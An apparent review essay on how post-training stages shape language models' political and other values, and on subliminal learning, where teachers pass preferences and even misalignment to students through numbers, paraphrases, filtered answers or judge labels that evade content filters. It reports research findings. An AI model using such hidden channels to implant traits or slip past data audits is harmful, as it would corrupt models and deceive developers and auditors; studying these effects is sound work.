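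*Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a study of the open Olmo models, gives preference training a larger role than *Value Drifts* does. *Value Drifts* records positions on public issues, whereas the Olmo study uses queries that put two values in conflict and ranks values by which ones the model's answers favour. The rankings changed significantly during both SFT and DPO for the instruction-following model. They changed less during SFT for the reasoning model, and least during reinforcement learning. Two answers can take the same position on rent caps and still differ in how cautious or frank they are, so the paired answers in a dataset may barely differ in stance but differ more in other values.

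### The method, or its settings?

The three methods in *Value Drifts* learned from the same opposed pairs, yet DPO moved stances far more than SimPO or PPO. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty limited PPO's updates and the target margin limited SimPO's. But varying the margin made little difference to SimPO's results, which counts against the second explanation.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a plausible alternative explanation. It was 20 times higher for DPO than for SimPO and PPO. Bhatia and colleagues used the settings that earlier work recommended for each method, so their comparison may reflect common practice, but it can't separate the effect of the formula from that of larger updates.

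Some of the paper's own results also show a larger effect from PPO. After SFT on Alpaca instead of WildChat, PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 when the labels favoured opposition, compared with 0.27 for DPO. The appendix lists identical changes for Llama and Qwen on every topic, which suggests a copying error in one of the two tables. But if either table is right, PPO can move stances substantially.

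One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that PPO learns from answers the model writes itself. A model that nearly always gives a neutral overview rarely produces a partisan answer for PPO to reinforce. Models trained on Alpaca took sides more often, which gave PPO more partisan answers to reinforce. DPO doesn't need the model to produce such answers, because the dataset supplies both answers in each pair.

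The effect of β in DPO is unclear. In the odds calculation, a smaller β lets the model move further from its reference, and Bhatia and colleagues report this pattern for PPO. For DPO, they write that a smaller β produced less drift. Their appendix plots these results without listing numbers. Since β also scales the DPO gradient, a short training run could in principle produce this result, but their statement may be a mistake. All the DPO results above used a β of 0.1.

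### When the data contain both sides

Few real datasets always favor the same side. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the balance between two groups' opinions and measured how closely the trained models matched it.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys in the United States and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They trained on half of these questions, with 25 rewordings of each, and used the other half to test whether a leaning spread to new questions. For each comparison, they made 11 versions of the training data, with the first group's answers making up 0%, 10% and so on up to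 100%.

Each DPO pair contained both groups' answers, so every pair had a wide value gap. The mixture determined how often each group's answer was chosen. Three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) followed five training paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. The earlier stages used balanced data, so the last stage usually began with a model that had no strong leaning.

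The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, counting only answers that match one group or the other:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A model that gives the Democratic answer to 84 questions, the Republican answer to 14 and some other answer to 2 has an agreement score of $84/98 = 0.86$. The amplification score compares this with the share of the data that favoured the Democratic answer. If that share was 70%, the model's amplification is $0.86 - 0.70 = 0.16$, or 16 percentage points. When the Democratic answer is in the minority in the data, amplification is the data share minus the agreement score, so a positive score always means that the model exaggerates the majority.

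The next table averages the published scores over the three models and three comparisons, for mixtures from 10% to 90% except the balanced one. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training path | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT alone | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |
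| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |

On the covered questions, the models' answers exaggerated the majority's share of the training data in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path. On new questions, the answers still moved towards the majority, but by less than its share of the data, so the scores were negative. This movement levelled off when the data became very one-sided.

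Some of the amplification comes from the scoring method, because Liu and colleagues counted only each model's most probable answer. A model that gave every Democratic answer a probability of 60% would reproduce a 60% mixture exactly, yet its agreement score would be 1. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on all five paths, most for SFT, but it didn't disappear. It also persisted when they mixed general task data into the training set and when they started from instruction-tuned models.

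A model trained with SFT alone and one trained with SFT and DPO can have similar agreement scores but very different confidence in their answers. The researchers measured confidence on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when the model is certain. With balanced data, confidence on the covered questions was below 0.25 after SFT alone and about 0.7 after SFT and DPO. The SFT model is undecided on many questions. The model that also had DPO takes fairly firm positions that happen to divide evenly between the groups, so someone who asks it about one topic may get a distinctly partisan answer.

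GRPO's amplification may be weaker because it learns from differences in score between a model's answers to the same question. If all eight answers pick the same option, they score alike and the model learns almost nothing. DPO makes a model more confident and its answers less varied, which may be why GRPO amplified least when it came after DPO. Liu and colleagues had switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain the weaker amplification. This gives some support to the idea that a lack of variety, and not just the KL penalty, limited PPO in *Value Drifts*.

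When the researchers trained the models to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, agreement scores followed the mixture closely. The models still learned the majority's leaning but no longer exaggerated it.

### Why balanced pairs leave a leaning in place

A developer might try to correct a model that leans left with preference data split equally between left and right. Liu and colleagues tested this approach by using SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, then training each one further on every mixture.

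A second round of SFT removed the leaning from all 11 versions when the new data were roughly balanced, with 40% to 60% Democratic answers. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. It brought the most partisan ones back to the middle only when a clear majority of the DPO data favoured the other party.

The two loss functions explain the difference. Take a question on which the model gives the Democratic answer, D, with a probability of 95% and the Republican answer, R, with a probability of 5%. In half of the DPO pairs D is the chosen answer, and in the other half it is R. Let $m$ be β times the change in the log-odds of D over R since DPO began. The average loss is then

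$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(m) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest at $m = 0$, where training starts. The pairs that favour D and the pairs that favour R push equally hard in opposite directions, so the model stays at 95%. DPO measures change relative to the reference model, here a frozen copy of the leaning model, so balanced pairs preserve the leaning.

SFT has no reference model. Its average loss on the same balanced answers is

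$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi(D) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi(R)$$

which is lowest when D and R are equally likely. At the start, an example with the answer R has a loss of $-\log 0.05 = 3.0$, while an example with D has a loss of only 0.05. The R examples therefore pull much harder, until the two answers are about even.

The odds formula also gives a rough idea of how lopsided the DPO data would have to be. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that favours D by 19 to 1 ends up even if R wins about 57% of the pairs. If the model favours D by a million to one, R has to win about 80%. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum. In the experiments, the learning rate for DPO was only a fortieth of that for SFT, which would make a strong leaning still harder to shift. Even at a higher rate, though, balanced pairs would not have removed it.

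Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were generally the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions never returned to an even balance, whatever mixture the researchers used in that stage. These models had gone through two skewed stages instead of one before the attempted correction, so the extra partisan training may explain part of the difficulty.

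The value gap that Bhatia and colleagues use measures how much two answers differ, not which side is preferred. In Liu's balanced data, every pair has a wide gap, but the gaps cancel out. Predicting how DPO will shift a model's values therefore requires knowing both how far apart the answers are and how often each side is chosen.

### Corrected models can relapse

Two models with the same leaning can also respond differently to pressure. Liu and colleagues tried to push Llama models that had reached similar positions in different ways towards the opposing party. They measured the flip rate: of the answers that matched the model's own side, the share that switched to the other side's answer.

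In one test, the prompt told the model to ignore earlier instructions and pick the opposing answer. In another, the researchers scaled down the change that the last training stage had made to the weights. All the models in this table ended up leaning Democratic after two stages of training:

| Leaning after the first stage | Flip rate when told to switch | Flip rate when the last stage is scaled down |
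|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

The models that started out Republican resisted the instruction most, but many of their answers reverted when the researchers weakened the last update. Later training had changed their answers without fully erasing the earlier leaning. Further fine-tuning towards the opposing side also flipped more answers in models whose first leaning had changed at a later stage than in models that had kept theirs. These differences would not appear in an ordinary test of the finished models, which measures only their current answers.

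The table covers only versions of Llama 3.1 8B and one pair of groups, and the models answered by choosing an option number. Forced choices can exaggerate a change in a model's politics, so the flip rates may not carry over to essays or conversations.

### What a reward model inherits

In the older RLHF pipeline, developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model can keep some of the original model's leanings no matter how carefully they choose the preference pairs.

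In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama 3 and others on Google's Gemma 2. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how it scored possible one-word answers. They classified the words with a psychology dictionary that separates agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "freedom" and "success"), from communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family").

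On 27 prompts about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 prompts about the worst thing. The difference was moderate and only relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring answers. When one developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

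The researchers found the same division in the probabilities that the language models assigned to these words before being trained as reward models. It appeared in the small pretrained versions they tested as well as in the instruction-tuned ones, so it began before preference training.

To see how much preference data it would take to remove the difference, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. With a second dataset, they varied the quantity from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. More data narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to narrow it substantially. The choice of dataset had little effect.

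Even that amount did not always close the gap. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. The researchers also found a large gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But that team's method was designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

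The preferences in this study are not political, and a liking for the word "freedom" is weak evidence of a view on rent caps. Most of the tests used single words, though the researchers cite earlier work that found a similar pattern in longer answers. Still, the study shows that a reward model's leaning need not come from its preference data. This makes it more credible, though not established, that the left lean Fulay and colleagues found was inherited from the base model.

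Earlier leanings can enter the RLHF pipeline in two ways. The KL penalty keeps the language model close to its reference model, and the reward model may bring leanings from its own base model. If the language model and reward model share a base, the penalty and the reward may favor the same leanings. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still starts from the reference model's probabilities.

### Reconciling the results

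The three studies seem to reach different conclusions about where a model's values come from. Bhatia and colleagues emphasise SFT, Liu and colleagues find some of the strongest amplification after DPO, and Christian and colleagues trace a lasting difference to pretraining. Much of the disagreement comes from the data each team used. Liu's pairs always contrasted one group's answer with another's, as Bhatia's synthetic pairs did, and DPO had a large effect in both cases. The two answers in an ordinary UltraFeedback pair seldom differ much in stance, so training on these pairs mostly leaves in place whatever the model learned earlier.

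The same reasoning may explain why Christian and colleagues needed so many pairs. Judges rarely have to choose between love and freedom in general preference datasets, so each pair carries little information about that preference. Pairs written to contrast the two might close the gap with far less data, but the researchers didn't test this. The numbers of pairs also can't be compared directly, because a reward model's ranking of words is too different from a language model's stance on abortion.

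The number of preference pairs is a poor guide to their effect on a model's values. Ten thousand pairs that consistently favour one side can matter more than several times as many pairs whose responses differ only in style. A balanced set can preserve an existing bias when used for DPO but remove it when used for SFT. The same pairs can also affect two models differently if the models had learned different things beforehand.

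These experiments trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, often on data with far more opinion than a commercial mixture would contain. None tracked a single value from pretraining through SFT and the reward model to the finished assistant. Doing so would be the most direct way to measure how much each stage contributes. It is feasible with fully open model families such as Olmo, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

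## Can a teacher pass on values in text that never mentions them?

A teacher can pass on at least simple preferences in text that never mentions them, and the effect is strongest when the student starts as a copy of the teacher's own model. Political leanings may pass between different models this way too, but the measured effects are small and could have another cause. In the experiments described so far, a careful reader could usually connect the training text to the values the student learned from it, even if only through economics or workplace policy. Researchers have since found transfer through number sequences, reworded sentences and answers to puzzles, which contain no stance for a classifier to detect.

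### Owls and numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a language model a system prompt saying it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that matched a strict format, such as "285, 574, 384". They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, to imitate these replies without the system prompt. According to a follow-up study, *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

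Cloud and colleagues compared the owl student with two controls. The first was the original model, which gave a baseline for how often it named owls without further training. The second was a student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, which tested whether training on numbers alone changed the answers. The owl student named owls more often than either control. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or worked through mathematics problems instead of listing numbers.

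Student models can pick up harmful behavior from a teacher, as well as harmless tastes. One teacher had become misaligned after training on insecure code, meaning it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues had it solve mathematics problems and kept only the correct solutions whose reasoning looked acceptable. The student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. Misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

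Cloud and colleagues concluded that the numbers contained patterns specific to one model. If the filters had instead missed a hidden reference to the trait, it should have affected any capable model trained on the numbers. But numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano without changing Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier checkpoint.

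### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change $\Delta_T$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how much each output responds to each weight. On the training inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them together:

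$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is a square, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student copies. This holds even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. But if the student starts from different weights, its matrix is different, the result is no longer a square, and the step may point away from the teacher.

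Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it a few extra outputs that had no task. They then trained a student network with the same starting weights to copy only those extra outputs, on images that contained no digits, and the student still learned to recognise digits.

The theorem covers less than the experiments do. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it guarantees only the direction of the first step, and that a teacher far from the starting point may be harder to follow. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that later steps in a digit classifier still pointed weakly towards the teacher. The owl teacher fits the theorem even less closely, because it had exactly the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. The theorem is a good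 reason to expect some transfer between matching models, but it doesn't predict how much.

Later work has weakened the shared-model condition without removing it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared small base models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They retrained two of the models to get versions that differed only in starting weights. They then had teachers that favoured an animal generate number sequences, and trained students on those sequences under many settings. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control student, and the median rise among those students.

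| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred more often than chance in every row, so the teacher and student do not strictly need to share a starting point, but the effect is far larger when they do. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that had damaged the student's general language ability.

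*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in larger models. A version of Qwen2.5 told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, another copy of Qwen2.5 named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same sequences, named cats in only a few percent. It had not named cats in any of 1,000 answers before training, so even this small effect was probably real.

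### From numbers to sentences

Developers rarely train assistants on random numbers, but Gisler and colleagues tested something closer to normal practice, paraphrasing. They started with 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, such as one about a software update. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano prompted to love a particular animal, reworded each sentence several times. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was. The researchers kept only the most faithful ones and removed any that contained words related to the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases.

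The comparison was with a student trained on paraphrases of the same sentences by a teacher without the animal prompt:

| Animal | Rise in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) |
| Elephant | 2.6 |
| Wolf | 2.1 |

The preference for owls, the best-known example of a trait passed on through numbers, did not clearly transfer through paraphrases. A result for one trait and one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to results for other traits or kinds of text.

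Gisler and colleagues then gave the teachers sentences that insulted their favourite animals. A dolphin-loving teacher had to reword claims that dolphins were ugly or vicious, and filters removed paraphrases that softened the insults. The students' preference for the teacher's favourite animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Reading about dolphins can't by itself explain this, because a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect. If political views behaved the same way, a model that favoured rent caps could faithfully reword arguments against them and still make its student favour them more. Nobody has shown this, and paraphrasing is a mechanical task that puts little pressure on a model's opinions. The study also used the same model as teacher and student throughout.

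Draganov and colleagues gave the teacher more freedom, in a method they call phantom transfer. They prompted a Gemma 3 model to like Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or another well-known subject, then had it answer ordinary instructions. They removed answers that mentioned the subject, and used a judge model, told what to look for, to remove those with subtler signs of approval. The remaining answers looked normal, but students trained on them still came to like the subject, whether they were from the teacher's own family or from the Qwen and OLMo families.

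The answers still contained weak hints, so this is not strictly subliminal. A teacher that liked New York, for example, recommended public transport in response to climate change. Feng and colleagues looked for such hints in the Catholicism data and found words like "grace", "reverence" and "discernment" in about one answer in 200. A different judge model rejected about half of a sample of the answers with these words, but only 2% of the others. When the researchers filtered newly generated data with this stricter judge, students named Catholicism about half as often in one setting, with a larger reduction in another.

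Hints of this kind have roughly the same meaning for any language model, which would explain why they work across model families when number patterns mostly don't. In preference data, the model that writes the answers often comes from a different family than the model that learns from them. Values are therefore more likely to pass through weak associations than through patterns only one model can use, and a long answer about housing or schools can contain many such associations.

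The student may also pick up a different preference from the one the teacher was given. Some students trained on the Stalin data came to favour Lenin, and some trained on the Catholicism data came to favour Eastern Orthodoxy. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that this is common even when teacher and student are the same model. They gave each teacher one of 30 preferences within a category, such as colours or cities, and measured how the student's probability of naming each of the 30 changed. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. When the teacher favoured emerald, for instance, the student's probability of naming green could rise more than its probability of naming emerald. An auditor who tests a student only for the teacher's exact position could therefore miss a shift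 towards a related one.

### Political leanings in puzzles and arithmetic

Liu and colleagues ran the test closest to politics. For each comparison (party, education and religion) and each training path, they took two Llama 3.1 8B models whose answers leaned towards opposite groups. These teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three datasets that don't ask for opinions. WinoGrande has short common-sense puzzles with two numbered options, MMLU has questions with four lettered options, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems with written solutions. Three smaller models then learned to reproduce the teachers' answers.

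Liu and colleagues measured the preference gap, which is the agreement score of one teacher's student minus the score of the opposed teacher's student. If the two students agree with Democrats on 53% and 49% of the questions that count, the gap is 4 points. The table gives the averages, with the teachers' own gap for comparison. "Covered" opinion questions are the ones the teachers were trained on.

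| Model | Gap on covered questions (points) | Gap on new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers (Llama 3.1 8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Student: Llama 3.2 3B | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Student: Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Student: OLMo 2 1B | 5.6 | 3.8 |

On the covered questions, the students took on between 2% and 9% of the difference between their teachers. The average gap was positive for every student, dataset, comparison and training path. This consistency is limited evidence because each grouping counts the same runs again, and the averages have no error bars. When Liu and colleagues retrained their larger models with different random seeds, agreement scores typically varied by 1 to 8 points, as much as the students' gaps. But each student's figure averages 45 pairs of runs, so much of that noise should cancel. Overall, a small shift probably occurred.

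The shift doesn't fit the shared-model condition very well. None of the students was the same model as its teacher, and the OLMo student moved further than the one from the teachers' own Llama family. If the answers had carried patterns that only a closely related model could use, the Llama student would probably have moved further. The students must have picked up something that quite different models can learn.

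One possible explanation is that the teachers passed on a habit of choosing certain option numbers. They had learned their opinions by answering survey questions with a number, and WinoGrande also asks for a number. The correct answer there is "1" about half the time, but the share of "1" answers ranged from 13% to 95% among the teachers, and two opposed teachers could differ by 65 points. In the religion comparison, which showed the strongest transfer, one group's usual answer had the higher option number on 67% of the covered questions, and the teachers that sided with this group chose "1" less often on WinoGrande. A student could learn from the puzzles to avoid "1", do the same on the survey and appear to have adopted the group's views.

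Liu and colleagues reply that students also shifted after training on MMLU, where opposed teachers chose each letter about equally often, and on GSM8K, which has no answer options. A simple preference for "1" therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the problem remains partly open, because when the researchers reversed the order of the survey options, the measured leaning of the models they had trained on opinions mostly reversed too. Those models had learned, at least in part, to pick certain positions on a numbered scale rather than certain opinions. Some form of that habit might pass to a student even through written arithmetic, and it would appear in the survey as a change in values. Giving the students the reversed survey, or asking for their views in open-ended questions, would help settle this.

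The teacher's measured leaning also did not determine how much its students changed. Liu and colleagues matched the teachers' agreement scores across the five training paths, but teachers trained with SFT and then only GRPO passed on the most, while those trained with SFT and then only DPO passed on the least.

### What does the student learn?

The leading explanation involves a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can make the model behave differently, for example more cheerfully. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector in the teacher, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes.

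They calculated the teacher's vector by averaging its activations with the animal prompt and subtracting the average with a neutral prompt. The student's vector was the average change that training had made to its activations. The two pointed in increasingly similar directions as training went on, while a student trained on neutral numbers showed little similarity. Blank and colleagues then intervened on both vectors:

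- Adding the student's vector to the untrained model made it express the preference without any training.
- Undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the effect.
- Removing the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers, with the animal prompt still in place, prevented nearly all of the transfer.

The account also explains why some traits fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, those whose vectors worked best when added directly to the model tended to transfer best, and the four whose vectors had no effect didn't transfer. It also explains why transfer fails between different models. A direction that represents cats also changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens, through connections that differ from one model to the next, so the direction can be recovered from the altered numbers only by a student with the same connections. *Subliminal Learning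 is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly attributes the effect to meaningless connections that teacher and student share.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Its rank limits how many independent directions that addition can use. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

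Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the most transfer. With about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a student trained at rank 1 named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce but isn't its cause. A developer who found no transfer in a small trial could still get it by training on more data from the same teacher.

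Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends heavily on context, and this finding still stands. In one test, a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named wolves in 50% of its answers when given that prompt and in 13% when given an empty one. The learned change seemed to act mainly through the words that appeared in every training example. A test with the wrong system prompt could therefore miss a preference that users would see.

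The steering account also has gaps. Tang and colleagues confirmed that teachers with effective steering vectors passed on more of their preference, but the relationship disappeared once they controlled for how strongly each teacher expressed it. They also found that number frequencies alone can carry much of the signal. Random sequences that used numbers in the same proportions as a biased teacher did kept 40–92% of the transfer in their Pythia models, but only 5–36% in their OLMo models. The student could still be learning a vector from these frequencies, so this finding is compatible with the steering account. The results suggest that what carries the signal varies between models.

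### From imitation to preference pairs

Nearly all of these students learned by imitation, through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or something close to it, so the results apply most directly to the SFT stage, where developers often use answers written by another model. They should also apply in part to methods such as ORPO that partly train the model to imitate the chosen answers.

DPO is different because whatever the two answers share tends to cancel. If one teacher writes both answers under the same conditions, both carry its traces, and the student should learn little from them. The traces matter more when one model writes the chosen answers and another the rejected ones, as in delta learning. Even then, a student from a third model family would probably pick up only the weak hints that any model can use, not the patterns specific to the teacher.

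Feng and colleagues tested a case that favoured transfer. A small OLMo 2 model answered each question twice, once with a prompt saying that it loved owls and once without. The researchers always labelled the owl-prompted answer as the chosen one. After removing pairs with any sign of owls, they used DPO to train another copy of the model and counted how many of its short stories featured an owl. Training on a random set of 4,000 pairs barely changed that number. When they instead picked the 4,000 pairs whose chosen answers the owl prompt best explained, transfer became clear in most settings.

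Real preference datasets are even less favourable to transfer. UltraFeedback's answers came from 17 models, so the chosen answers don't all carry traces of the same teacher. Dilution also weakened phantom transfer at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning when Feng and colleagues replaced part of the Reagan data with clean answers. A dataset whose chosen answers all come from one model lacks this protection, which matters most if the student belongs to the same family. Even if the model writing the answers is neutral, the judge could still influence the student. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) investigates the judge's labels as a separate channel.

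## Can values pass through the labels or the choice of pairs alone?

A model can shape a preference dataset without writing any of it, by ranking answers from another source or choosing which existing pairs to keep. Researchers have passed simple traits to student models in both ways, and a judge's scores in reinforcement learning have had a similar but very small effect. None of these experiments tried to pass on a political position. One small study looked for human raters' opinions in models trained on their choices and found no reliable sign of them.

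### How well does a pair fit an instruction?

Most of this research relies on one calculation. Take an instruction such as "You love cats" and a preference pair that has nothing to do with cats. Give a model the prompt and both answers, once with the instruction as its system prompt and once without, and note the log-probability it assigns to each answer. The score is the amount by which the instruction increases the model's preference for the chosen answer:

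$$w = \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x, s) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the instruction, $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. In an invented case, the log-probabilities are:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | −42.0 | −47.0 | 5.0 |
| Without it | −43.0 | −46.5 | 3.5 |

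The score is 5.0 − 3.5 = 1.5, so the instruction multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Even without the instruction, the chosen answer's log-probability was 3.5 nats higher than the rejected one's, perhaps because the chosen answer was clearer, and the subtraction removes that difference. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens, its gain of 1 nat makes each token only about 1% more probable on average, so someone reading the pair would see no trace of cats.

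Apart from the factor β, the score has the same form as the margin in the DPO loss. DPO compares the model in training with its reference, while the score compares a model under the instruction with the same model without it. A student that behaved as if it had the instruction would therefore have a lower DPO loss on this pair (0.62 instead of 0.69 when β is 0.1). If a training set contains thousands of pairs with high scores, DPO can reduce the loss by making the student behave as though the instruction were always there.

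### A judge that only ranks

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether a judge could pass on a trait by ranking a neutral student's own answers. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers, and a second copy of the model acted as the judge. For each continuation, the researchers calculated how much the judge's log-probability rose when they replaced its neutral system prompt with one saying that the judge loved a particular animal. The continuation with the largest rise became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest became the rejected answer.

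The researchers then trained one student with these labels and another with the labels swapped. With DPO, both students learned from the same lists, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the labels. With SFT, one student imitated the chosen lists and the other imitated the rejected ones. A third student, the control, learned from pairs that a neutral judge had ranked.

The researchers asked each student its favourite animal in 50 versions of a multiple-choice question with five options. The table shows, apparently in percentage points, how much more the student trained on normal labels preferred the target animal than the student trained on swapped labels did.

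| Target animal | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 13.34 | 6.57 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 13.24 | 12.13 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.36 | 4.48 |

With DPO, the normal labels raised the preference for cats by 5.47 relative to the control, and the swapped labels lowered it by 7.87. For lions, the figures were +9.51 and −3.73. Reversing the labels reversed the shift, which is good evidence that the labels carried the preference. The preference for pandas hardly changed, at +0.29 and −1.07. Comparing the methods is harder because the researchers used up to 30,000 pairs for DPO but at most 10,000 examples for SFT.

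Magistrali and colleagues also ran the same test on students trained by the method of Cloud and colleagues, which uses number lists written by a biased teacher. These students exceeded their control by 6.52 for cats, 1.40 for lions and 4.64 for pandas. The fair comparison is with the normally labelled DPO students, because the totals in the table also include the effect of swapping. On that comparison, ranking alone had a much larger effect than a teacher's text for lions, a slightly smaller one for cats and a much smaller one for pandas.

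In a second round, the trained students wrote new lists for the judge to rank. The effect of SFT grew for all three animals, reaching 3.72 for lions. The effect of DPO shrank, from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats and from 13.24 to 9.58 for lions. The abstract's description of traits strengthening over repeated rounds therefore holds only for SFT.

The judge picked which two of the five continuations to compare, as well as which of the two was better. There are 20 ways to choose a winner and a loser from five, so each pair could carry about 4.3 bits, though the researchers describe the labels as carrying a single bit per comparison. Swapping the labels shows that their direction matters, but the labels might have a smaller effect if the judge hadn't picked the pairs.

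### Would an ordinary judge do the same?

Developers who use a model as a judge usually ask it for a written score or choice rather than comparing its log-probabilities under two system prompts. Magistrali and colleagues came closer to this practice by showing the judge two lists and asking which better reflected its "inner preferences". They presented the lists in both orders and averaged the results to reduce bias towards one position.

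When the judge was only prompted to love the target animal, the results were the opposite of what was expected. On most questions, the student with normal labels should have preferred that animal more than the student with swapped labels did. It did so on none of the 50 questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge trained to have the preference did better for lions and pandas, but still failed almost completely for cats.

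A reversal on all 50 cat questions is a large difference in the wrong direction, though the researchers interpret these results as weaker transfer. The judge's choices may have carried a misleading signal, or the two students may have differed by chance. The published margins of error can't distinguish between these explanations because they reflect only variation between questions, not between repeated training runs. The same weakness makes the small SFT and panda effects in the main experiment hard to trust.

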